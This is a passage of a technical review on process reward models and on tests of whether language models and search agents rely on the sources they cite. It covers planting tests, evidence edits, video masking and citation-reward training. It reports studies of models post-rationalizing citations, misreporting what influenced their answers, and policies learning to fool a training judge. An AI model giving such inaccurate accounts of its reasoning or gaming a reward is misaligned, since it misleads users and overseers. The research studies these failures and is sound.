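Across two PRMs and three policies, adjusting the selected features raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on competition problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. Altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the selected features did affect the score. But they may also have been related to correctness. Song and colleagues chose features that were unusually active or inactive on wrong steps with high scores, and a feature that tracks a real kind of mistake would also meet that criterion.

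A citation marker could become such a feature too. If most of the cited steps in a PRM's training data were good, the PRM might learn to reward the "[2]" itself. None of these experiments tested this by adding or removing citations, but it would be easy to do.

### Teaching a PRM what a step depends on

Besides correcting scores for the influence of length and style, developers can train the PRM on pairs of examples that differ only in whether a step follows from what came before. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build such pairs from symbolic facts and rules. They start with a chain of reasoning verified step by step by a logic program, then insert an error at a chosen point. For most kinds of error, the program checks that the new conclusion can't be derived from the facts and earlier steps. It also recomputes the later steps as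 if the error were true, so the flawed chain stays coherent. Finally, they translate both chains into ordinary English with the same names and background.

One of their examples concerns a baker called Monkey Buns. Roughly, the rule is that he is cheerful if exactly one of two statements is true. The statements are that baking brings him joy and that he makes animal-shaped pastries. He isn't cheerful, so the statements are either both true or both false. The sound chain first establishes that he makes the pastries and then concludes that baking brings him joy. The flawed chain skips the first step and draws the same conclusion, which is unsupported because both statements could be false. Both chains end with the same correct answer, so an outcome reward would score them the same.

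Chi and Wang trained PRMs on 20,000 examples. Only 4.3% had a missing premise, while more than half confused logical connectives, for instance by reading "exactly one" as "at least one". When the PRMs chose among eight solutions on seven sets of logic problems, this training raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. The best existing scorers, trained on other reasoning data, reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the gains over them were only 1.6 and 0.5 percentage points.

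The comparison between Chi and Wang's Llama PRM and a majority vote is also uncertain. They report an average of 57.4% for the vote, but the seven scores they list for it average 60.9%, which would be higher than the PRM's average. Training raised the Llama model's F1 for finding the first error in mathematics solutions from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low.

Finding the first unsupported step is hard even for much stronger models. On 100 of these synthetic chains, Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of chains. GPT-5 judged 86.6% of steps correctly and found the first error in 57.5% of chains.

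This training teaches logical dependence between statements. A PRM that learned it perfectly would reject "so it opened 68 years before 2000" if nothing earlier had established the year, but would accept the step if passage 2 gave the year, even if the policy had recalled the date without using passage 2.

A test with images comes closer to testing the use of cited evidence, because the reward model has to use something outside the reasoning. In *RelPRM*, Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) took 100 questions about images. For each, they wrote a correct and an incorrect version of two steps, a calculation and a description of how things in the image were related. An existing visual PRM scored the correct calculation higher in 95% of pairs, but the correct description higher in only 64%. In one case, changing 20 cos 60° = 10 to 20 cos 60° = 11 cut the score from 0.818 to 0.037, while calling the wrong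 side of a triangle "opposite" raised it from 0.924 to 0.963. The PRM could check the calculation from the text alone but needed the image to check the description.

Gui and colleagues then trained a PRM on computer-generated scenes, keeping the wording of a step fixed while editing the image. If moving an object made the step false, training pushed the step's score with the edited image below its score with the original. If the edit was irrelevant, training kept the score steady, so these edits served as a control. They also trained the PRM on simplified images that kept only the relevant evidence. The share of correct rankings rose from 64% to 82% for descriptions and from 95% to 97% for calculations.

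Developers could try the same training with text by keeping the step "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 [2]" fixed, changing the year in passage 2 to 1936, and training the PRM to give the step a lower score. This would make the PRM better at checking whether a passage supports a step. But the policy wrote the step before anyone edited passage 2, so developers can't tell from the new score whether the policy relied on that passage.

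## Tests of whether models use the sources they cite

Some researchers have tested whether models rely on the sources they cite by planting a few words of a model's answer in another passage to see whether the model switches its citation to that passage. Others have changed or hidden the evidence to see whether the answer changes. Most of the models in these tests are small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

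### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues devised a planting test for post-rationalization, which works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. A program copies a few words of the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement. The passage it did cite stays in place.
3. The model answers the same question again from the altered set.
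4. The program checks whether the statement now cites the passage with the planted words.

Suppose the model writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 [2]", and passage 4 is about ferries. The program adds "Sydney Harbour Bridge opened" to the end of passage 4. Passage 4 still doesn't give the opening year, so a model that cites the passage where it found the year should still cite passage 2. If it switches to passage 4, it probably chose the citation by matching words.

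Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model read five passages for each. The planted phrases were short, such as "Emperor penguin". When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but never cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

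The original statement reappeared in only 63–70% of the reruns, and the 12% figure is 116 of the 936 reruns in which it reappeared. Wallat and colleagues also had to assume that the extra words changed only the citation and not how the model reached its answer. Checking this would mean looking inside the model. Command R+ may also be unusually prone to word matching, because it normally writes an answer without citations first and then writes it again with them.

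### The missing control

These rates count every citation of the altered document, including any the model would have made without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control rate, which is how often the model cites the unaltered passage.

They could work out most of the control rates before running anything. When the program plants words in a retrieved passage that the statement didn't cite, removing those words restores the original input exactly. Their models used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, so the restored input produces the original answer, in which the statement doesn't cite the passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and the raw rate equals the effect of planting.

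The opposite happens if the program plants words in a passage that the answer cites for another sentence and then counts any citation of that passage. The control rate is then 100%, again because of how the program picked the passage. The raw rates for this version were 79–90%, which would suggest that post-rationalization is very common. But subtracting the control rate gives −10 to −21 points, so planting made the models cite the passage less often. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that matched the original statement, the control rate fell to about zero and the effect was 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage, so how to interpret it depends on whether they required the citation to be on the matching statement. Their description leaves this unclear.

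Only the version with a passage from a different question needed new runs, because it changes both the passage and the planted words. Without planted words, the models cited that passage in 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

Khan and Bhuyan also scored every rerun, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer. The same four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing had been planted, because the model tended to repeat itself, so their reappearance is not evidence that planting had an effect.

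In their main test, a program took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the model's answer and added them to retrieved passages that the sentence had not cited. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available.

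This happened for 14.0% of the model's cited sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which all use Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether RAGTruth's rate is lower because of its sources or its longer answers. Either way, quoting one dataset's rate as a property of the model would be a mistake.

The 14.0% is far below the 57% for Command R+ on the same kind of question. Scoring every rerun explains only part of the difference. If the planted words reappeared in 60% of the reruns and all the moved citations were in those reruns, counting only them would raise the rate from 14.0% to about 23%. The rest of the difference could come from differences between the models or the planted phrases, or from Command R+'s separate citing stage.

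### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the same Qwen model. Search-R1 and ReSearch learned mainly from outcome rewards, while R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of these rewards depended on which passage a sentence cited. The table shows the percentage of cited sentences whose citation followed the planted words.

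| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents clearly improved on the base model. R-Search scored higher than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 points, 95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference wasn't significant under a looser way of counting citations.

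The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, but it could have missed a smaller one that would matter in practice. For example, it could have missed a 6-point drop on Natural Questions, which would cut the base model's rate by more than 40%.

The lack of improvement is what one would expect from rewards that ignore citations. It is weaker evidence about how the agents behave in use, because Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This kept the evidence equal but put the agents in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same search data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data.

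### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for the moved citations. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage contains the answer's words, so a model that cites it may just be following instructions. The altered cartoon summary, for example, names the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a reader could take as a garbled statement of the answer. The prompt also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite only one passage even when two seemed to support the sentence. Reading a sample of the cases would show how often this explanation applies, but Khan and Bhuyan haven't done this.

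Work on model internals gives some support to the word-matching explanation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its preference for adding a citation. For a question about Uganda, copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove that preference, although the question's text was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name that appears in both the document and the question. Activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

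Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90% of missing citations by strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. If so, a model could take the answer "1932" from passage 2 and still choose the citation "[2]" by a separate, cruder process. Their main evidence comes from one model reading very short documents, and the result may not hold for longer reasoning.

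This possibility limits what the planting test can show about reliance. A model that reads the year in passage 2 but chooses citations by matching words will fail the test, even though it relied on the right passage. The test is good at catching careless citation, but it does not detect post-rationalization when a model recalls every answer from memory and then carefully cites the passage with the best support.

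That matters for Khan and Bhuyan's proposal to use the test in training. After the policy writes an answer, a program would plant some of the answer's words in an uncited passage, score the policy again, and subtract a penalty if the citation moved. They point out that this needs no judge model and fits into existing training methods such as GRPO, but they haven't tried it. A policy could avoid the penalty by relying more on its sources, but it could also do so by getting better at finding passages that support what it would have written anyway.

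### Changing the fact

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests whether models' answers, rather than their citations, depend on the passages provided. It covers five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 800 questions from five passages. A program then found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages, and ran the model again. The paper classes the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

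The share from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Llama reached 15.7%, almost twice the rate of the Qwen model nearest in size. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same percentage as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend heavily on the size of the edit. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the edit moved the year by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A reward based on this test would therefore rate the same policy as more or less reliant on memory depending on how large the edits were.

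In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, gave the altered value but also gave a different value from memory and flagged that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these 140 answers as coming from the passages because they included the new value. Excluding them would raise the model's share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20% (56 of 280). Such an answer is arguably the best possible response to a false passage, but a program that only looks for the old or new number has trouble scoring it.

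The first version of the test also left some copies of the original value in place. It edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so an article called "2016 Summer Olympics" could still give the original year. A model that read the title then looked as if it were answering from memory. Editing the titles as well, and dropping questions that contained the original value, roughly halved the measured rates.

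Memory may still have played a large part in the original answers, despite the low rates. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give 220 of the values without any passages, and it switched to the altered value for 191 of them. In those 191 cases, either the passage or memory was enough to produce the original answer, so the test can't show which one the model used.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to predict the test's verdicts without running the model on altered evidence. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A standard support check, in which a separate model checks whether a passage implies the claim, averaged 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

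They explain this failure by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because the verifier read the *altered* passages, none of which contained the remembered number. For the 7-billion-parameter model, searching the cited passage for the claimed number would have flagged all 35 claims from memory but only 3.5% of the cited claims from the passages. The experiment therefore shows that these verifiers are poor at noticing a wrong number, which is a serious but more fixable problem.

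Scores based on deleting evidence did only a little better. The necessity score averaged 0.59 and the sufficiency score 0.67, while ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues tried on one model, scored 0.51. Their best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and reached 0.79. But at every threshold they chose, fewer than half of the claims these methods flagged came from memory. They conclude that this signal measures what the model knew, which is a poor guide to what it used. The signal's score fell to 0.65 on values that the 7-billion-parameter model could already give without the passages.

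The documents an answer cites can also differ from the ones whose deletion changes it. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the right two documents. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect, while removing each of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. One example can't show how common this is, and some of those changes may have come from removing any document at all, rather than from losing what that document said.

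### Masking the cited part of a video

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, designed a masking test for models that answer questions about videos. They trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to write reasoning in which each step cites some frames and a rectangular box within them. The model then answers each question three times:

- It sees the original video and cites its evidence.
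- It sees the video with those cited boxes blacked out.
- It sees the video with boxes of the same size blacked out at random positions on the same frames.

Among answers that were correct on the original video, they calculated the flip rate, the share that became wrong, for each kind of masking. They call the difference the cite gap:

*cite gap = flip rate with cited boxes masked − flip rate with random boxes masked*

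Both kinds of masking hide the same area for the same length of time, so a clear gap between them means the cited area matters more than an equal area elsewhere. Nobody has to label the evidence, because the boxes come from the model's own answer.

The questions came from CLEVRER, which has computer-generated videos of colliding objects, and NExT-QA, which has real videos of people and animals. The table shows the results for the pooled answers of several models.

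| What the test blacked out | Flip rate | Flip rate of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, CLEVRER | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes, NExT-QA | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Named entity on every frame, NExT-QA | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, masking the cited boxes flipped more than twice as many answers as masking random ones. On NExT-QA, masking cited boxes flipped only slightly more answers than masking random ones. Models ignoring the videos and guessing from the questions does not explain this small difference, because it remained small among answers that became wrong when the whole video was black. Masking the cited boxes flipped 4.5% of those answers, and masking random boxes flipped 3.9%. The same contrast between datasets appeared in a single model trained on both kinds of video, with flip rates for cited and random boxes of 16.5% and 7.7% on CLEVRER, but 2.8% and 2.5% on NExT-QA.

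### Why an ordinary check misses the difference

The usual check on such citations, called a grounding check, tests whether the box is in the right place. On CLEVRER, a program compares the box with the known position of the object that the step names. For the four models trained on CLEVRER reasoning, 76–78% of boxes matched. On NExT-QA, an object detector looks for the named person or thing on the cited frame. Between 60% and 62% of boxes matched the detector's box, compared with 17–19% of random boxes. (When a person judged the NExT-QA boxes, 52% were on the right thing, so the detector may be a little generous. It also belongs to the same family as the one that drew the training boxes.)

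Both sets of citations pass because the check only compares the step with the place it cites. If a step cites a box around a dog, and the dog is in the box, the step passes whether or not the answer depends on that box. This support check for video has the same limitation as a support check for text. The cite gap on NExT-QA stayed small even when every box matched the detector's.

A small gap could mean that the model never used the cited box, or that it used the box but could find the same information elsewhere. The second explanation is plausible for NExT-QA, where the named person or thing was visible on 14 of 16 frames on average and a citation covered only two. Blacking out those two frames would usually leave the person or thing visible on most of the others.

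Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore used a detector to find each person or thing named in the reasoning and blacked it out in all 16 frames. This flipped 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% when they blacked out equal areas elsewhere. When the right response was to accept an option, the rates were 18.0% and 7.6%. The answers did depend on the named people and things, though barely on the cited boxes.

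Other results leave the choice between redundancy and disuse open. After the cited boxes went black, 67–74% of the new steps cited a different box on the same frame, as one would expect if the model was finding its evidence elsewhere. But if redundancy were the whole explanation, the gap should grow when a citation covers more of the frames that show the entity, and it did so in only one of five models. The training examples could also have encouraged disuse. A larger model wrote the NExT-QA reasoning after seeing the correct answer, and the researchers attached the same steps to both a right and a wrong option. Of 100 examples that they checked by hand, 92 only located or described things, with questions such as "Where is the white dog?", and nothing tied the final answer to the boxes. (Their attempts to fix such problems with process rewards had no measurable effect.)

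The large gap on CLEVRER also needs careful interpretation, because the original model, which wrote no reasoning steps, had a gap of 6.3 points when the researchers masked the known evidence. A positive cite gap therefore shows that the answer depends on the cited evidence, but not that the model reached the answer through the step containing the citation.

The choice of control also matters. In CLEVRER's sparse scenes, a random box mostly covers empty floor. One model, trained only on NExT-QA reasoning, often cited the wrong object on CLEVRER, yet its gap was 3.0 points. When the control box happened to cover another object, the gap fell to 0.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For text, this suggests comparing the effect of removing passage 2 with that of removing another passage about the bridge, since almost any relevant passage would look important compared with one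 about an unrelated subject.

### Larger models and deployed agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a planting test or masked the cited evidence on a current frontier model or a deployed research agent. The largest model in the citation tests described here is Command R+, from 2024. Among the Qwen models, the share of claims from memory rose with size, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The trend may not hold for larger models that also differ in training and in how they search.

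The available scores for deployed agents mostly measure whether cited sources support the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a "citation faithfulness" score of 0.417 on scientific questions and interprets this as a sign of low reliance on the cited text. But the score compares claims with passages without altering the passages to see whether the claims change. A model that used a passage but misread it could also score low.

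Some experiments have altered the evidence given to larger agents, but measured what the agents did rather than what they cited. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld one decisive record from agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models in 43 test cases. This made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, though they still acted in about half of the cases.

The closest test of frontier models concerns suggestions from users. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven models questions and a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it in at most one of the four reruns.

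When a suggestion changed a model's answer, nine of the eleven models named it in only 1–31% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini named it in 71%, but also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. None of the models was much better than chance at reporting what had changed its answer.

These figures may not carry over to documents, because a model may be more reluctant to credit a user's guess than a published source. When Zhou and colleagues gave one small model written passages, it made the opposite error, often crediting passages that hadn't affected its answer. One would expect a model that has learned to cite to err more in this way.

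In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied which sources a search agent running on GPT-5.4 cites, not which ones it relies on. They saved the agent's searches, changed one document, and had the model rewrite only the final answer. Each changed document had a competitor that supported the same fact. Rewriting a document with headings and lists instead of continuous prose increased its citations by half a citation per answer, from about 2.7, while the competitor's citations hardly changed. A document's layout can therefore increase its citation count even when its facts stay the same.

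When they reran exactly the same input, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document also changed, which would complicate a planting test on such a model. Khan and Bhuyan could assume a control rate of zero because greedy decoding reproduced the original answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of how individual documents affect a 7-billion-parameter search agent, also turns off random sampling to avoid this noise. Developers of commercial models may not offer that setting, and even with it, outputs can vary slightly. A tester would then have to run the unaltered input many times to measure how often the citation changes between identical runs, since that rate could be as large as the 14% effect that Khan and Bhuyan found.

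## Training experiments that reward citations for supporting the claim

Khan and Bhuyan tested search agents trained with rewards that did not depend on citations, and found that the agents cited no more carefully than the base model. The simplest citation reward is a support check, which needs no altered passages, control edits or repeated runs. Several groups have trained policies with support checks, and most report better answers as well as better citations.

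### Turning a support check into a reward

Most of these rewards follow the same procedure:

1. A language model splits the policy's output into separate claims.
2. A program looks up the text that each claim cites.
3. A verifier decides whether that text supports the claim. The verifier can be an entailment model, which is a small network trained to decide whether one text implies another, or a general language model with written instructions, usually called a judge.
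4. A program averages the verdicts and combines them with the outcome reward.

One way to combine them is

*reward = outcome × (1 − w + w × share of claims supported)*

where *w* is the weight on support. Suppose a policy answers the bridge question correctly with 68, so the outcome is 1. On the way it writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 [2]" and "John Bradfield oversaw its construction [4]". Passage 2 gives the year, but passage 4 is about ferries, so the verdicts are 1 and 0 and half the claims have support. With *w* at 0.3, the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The same answer with both claims supported would get 1, and a wrong answer would get 0 however good its citations were.

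GRPO then compares these rewards within a group. Four answers with rewards of 1, 0.85, 0 and 0 get advantages of about +1.15, +0.83, −0.99 and −0.99, so training favors both correct answers and slightly prefers the one with better citations. But if all four answers are correct, with rewards of 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.85, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Only the citations affect the advantages in this case, and a small *w* doesn't weaken their effect because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Questions that a policy always gets right will often be ones it can answer from memory, where post-rationalization is easiest.

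### Rewarding reasoning that fits the search results

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, rewarded a search agent for reasoning that fits what it has just retrieved. They first measured how often existing agents reasoned this way. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Search-R1's reasoning after a search passed 68.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 56.4% of the time on HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from more than one document.

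Their training method, VERITAS, adds two terms to Search-R1's outcome reward:

*reward = exact match + 0.05 × (reasoning fits the retrieved text) + 0.02 × (answer appears in the reasoning)*

The policy was the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5. Calling Claude throughout training would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers had an earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, label Search-R1's reasoning and then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of the labels. This smaller judge supplied the second term. For the third, a program searched for the answer's words in the last stretch of reasoning. The researchers had also tried an entailment model, but on Natural Questions it accepted only 58% of Search-R1's answers, while the word search accepted 81%. They read the examples and found that the entailment model often rejected sound pairs, which they attributed to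 the answers being so short.

On three sets of general questions, the share of reasoning that passed the judge rose from 0.734 with Search-R1 to 0.853 with VERITAS. On four sets of multi-step questions it rose less, from an average of 0.514 to 0.572. Accuracy over all seven sets went from 43.1% to 44.5%, or to 44.7% when training used only the exact-match term and the judge's term. Three further runs of that simpler version scored 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the gain is small but fairly stable. (The researchers did not repeat the training of Search-R1 itself.)

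Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning led to more correct answers, but the results for individual question sets don't fit this conclusion well. With the simpler version, the judge's score on Natural Questions rose from 0.762 to 0.933, while accuracy rose only from 48.2% to 48.6%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354, yet accuracy rose more than on any other set, from 38.1% to 42.3%. The extra reward seems to have helped, but it may not have done so by making the reasoning agree more with the documents.

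The rise to 0.853 probably also overstates the improvement, because the same model supplied the training reward and scored the finished policy. The policy could have learned to produce outputs that this model accepts by mistake.

The researchers had to delay the new reward. When they applied it from the start, the judge's average score reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. When they waited until the end of the first pass through the data and then raised the weight gradually, the score was lower, at 0.697, but accuracy was 44.7%. They attribute the difference to the policy settling too early on responses the judge scored highly. Raising either weight above 0.05 also reduced accuracy.

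### Rewarding a chain of cited facts

An agent can cite good evidence for its last step and still have skipped most of the question. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) gives an example from an agent trained only on outcomes. The question describes a city by its stone buildings, military school and bus depot, mentions a highway from there to a scenic parkway, and asks which body took over the parkway in the early 1970s. The agent recognized the parkway and correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, with a citation, but never worked out that the city was Kingston, Ontario. It wondered about Ottawa in its notes and left the city out of its final response.

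Citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) give the agent credit for the rest of the chain. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to find. Once the agent has answered, a judge looks for the name the agent gave to each placeholder, then checks whether the cited web pages support each fact with those names filled in. In the final connectivity check, a program links any two facts that share a named entity and counts only the facts it can reach from the final answer.

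A simplified version of the parkway question shows why this matters. Suppose it contains five facts:

- The commission took over the parkway.
- The parkway was once part of the highway.
- The bus depot gives access to the highway.
- The city's buses serve the depot.
- The city was once a capital.

An agent that never found Kingston could name another former capital and cite a page confirming that it had been one. If it also had support for the first two facts, it would score three out of five without the connectivity check. But the other capital's buses don't serve the depot, so the fact about the capital has no supported link to the answer. The check removes that fact, and the score falls to two.

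The researchers then combined this with the outcome reward:

*reward = outcome × (1 − w + w × connected share / highest connected share in the group)*

They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 synthetic questions, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. Both models had first learned to imitate search sessions by a larger model, GLM-4.6. They compared CaRR with GRPO using the outcome reward alone. When the agents could read as much text as in training, CaRR raised average accuracy on four benchmarks of hard search questions by 5.1 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. With twice that allowance, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy with the larger allowance.

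| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| Outcome reward only (*w* = 0) | 28.7 |
| CaRR, *w* = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| CaRR, *w* = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| CaRR, *w* = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| CaRR, *w* = 0.3, no connectivity check | 31.9 |
| CaRR, *w* = 0.3, no check that the agent named each entity | 34.3 |
| CaRR, *w* = 0.3, citation reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Removing the connectivity check lowered performance by 4.7 points. Zhang and colleagues report that without it, the agents learned to find entities that satisfied isolated facts but were unrelated to the answer, like the wrong capital in the example.

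Accuracy also fell when *w* rose from 0.3 to 0.5, though it stayed higher than with outcome rewards alone. The proposed explanation is that a high weight distracts the policy from finding the right answer. Wrong answers get no reward at any weight, so the distraction must come from how correct answers are rewarded relative to each other. A correct answer with no supported facts gets 0.7 when *w* is 0.3, but only 0.5 when *w* is 0.5. During training, agents also got zero reward if they exceeded a text limit, so documenting every fact could keep them from reaching the answer.

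Giving the citation reward to wrong answers did the most damage. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain few or no correct ones. When every answer in a group is wrong, an outcome reward gives no signal, but adding a citation reward gives the wrong answer with the best citations a positive advantage and makes it more likely. VERITAS also gives wrong answers a small reward but seems to have avoided this problem. One likely reason is its use of PPO, an older training algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of with the rest of a group, so a bonus of 0.05 stays small.

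The accuracy gains are hard to attribute to citation support in particular. CaRR jointly rewards identifying every hidden entity, citing pages that support the facts, and linking the facts to the answer. The researchers tested removing the first and third components one at a time, but they did not train a version that removed only the citation requirement. Under outcome rewards, the agents searched less as training went on, while under CaRR they searched more after an initial dip. Agents that search longer and check more of the question's conditions would probably do better on hard questions even without a reward for citations.

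The citations improved moderately. The questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved had an average of 10.1 facts each. The agent trained on outcomes had cited support and a connection for 4.0 of them, the imitation-only agent for 4.5, and the CaRR agent for 5.2. Even the CaRR agent's correct answers therefore lacked this for about half of the facts.

### Using verdicts on single steps

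CaRR scores an answer once it is finished. Kim and colleagues instead used their PRM's verdicts to decide between alternative next steps while the reasoning was still under way. From each point, their policy model proposed up to three continuations, and a search program explored where they led. Each step then got a value:

*value = average score of the answers it led to + 0.3 × PRM verdict*

The PRM's verdict is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Two alternative steps might lead to answers with average scores of 0.60 and 0.70. If the PRM approved only the first, their values would be 0.90 and 0.70, and the first would be preferred even though its answers scored lower. The researchers collected 15,877 such pairs and trained the policy, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to make the preferred step in each pair more likely than the rejected one.

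Using the PRM to choose preference pairs raised average exact-match accuracy over five question sets to 34.5%, compared with 32.7% using answer scores alone. It also reduced the share of preferred paths that reached the right answer despite a flawed step, from 19.8% to 10.7%.

The results for other weights make the accuracy gain look less reliable. A weight of 0.5 gave 31.4%, worse than using no PRM, but a weight of 1.0 gave 33.4%. I see no obvious reason for accuracy to rise, fall and rise again as the weight increases, so I suspect that much of this is variation between training runs. If runs vary by a point or two, the 1.8-point gain could be partly luck.

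Steps that issue a search query made up 71% of the PRM's training data, and final answers made up another 28%. The rubric's criteria for a query are that it is specific and brings back relevant documents. The PRM therefore does not mainly reward citing, and much of what the policy learned was probably how to search.

The PRM also writes a critique with each verdict, but using these critiques to create training data made the policy less accurate. The researchers took questions that the policy had failed, showed the original Qwen model the critique of the failed step, and had it continue from the last sound step. Adding the new attempts to the training pairs raised the rate at which the policy separated preferred from rejected steps during training from 81% to 91%, but lowered accuracy on the test questions from 34.5% to 23.8%. The rewritten steps were full of comments on the critique, which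 the policy would never see in use.

### Switching the citation reward off

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that seems to contradict all this. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent, built on Qwen3, that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Most of its reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model wrote for each question and revised during training. The citation reward supplemented these rubrics.

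To compute it, GPT-4.1-mini gave each cited claim two scores. The first, *r*, is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. The second, *p*, is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation loses its score only if the judge thinks it needed one. The scores combine as follows:

*claim score = 2 × r × p / (r + p)*

*citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a retrieved text*

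A partly supported claim with a relevant source therefore scores two thirds. The second term catches invented references, but it is lenient. A report would still get 0.4 if all its citations pointed to retrieved texts but none of those texts supported the claims they were cited for.

Shao and colleagues switched this reward off after 650 training steps (here, updates to the policy) because it had stopped rising and the calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. To test its effect, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 twice, with and without the citation reward. The run with it averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks of long answers, while the run without it averaged 61.2 and scored higher on three of the four. With only one run of each kind, a gap of 0.6 is best treated as no difference.

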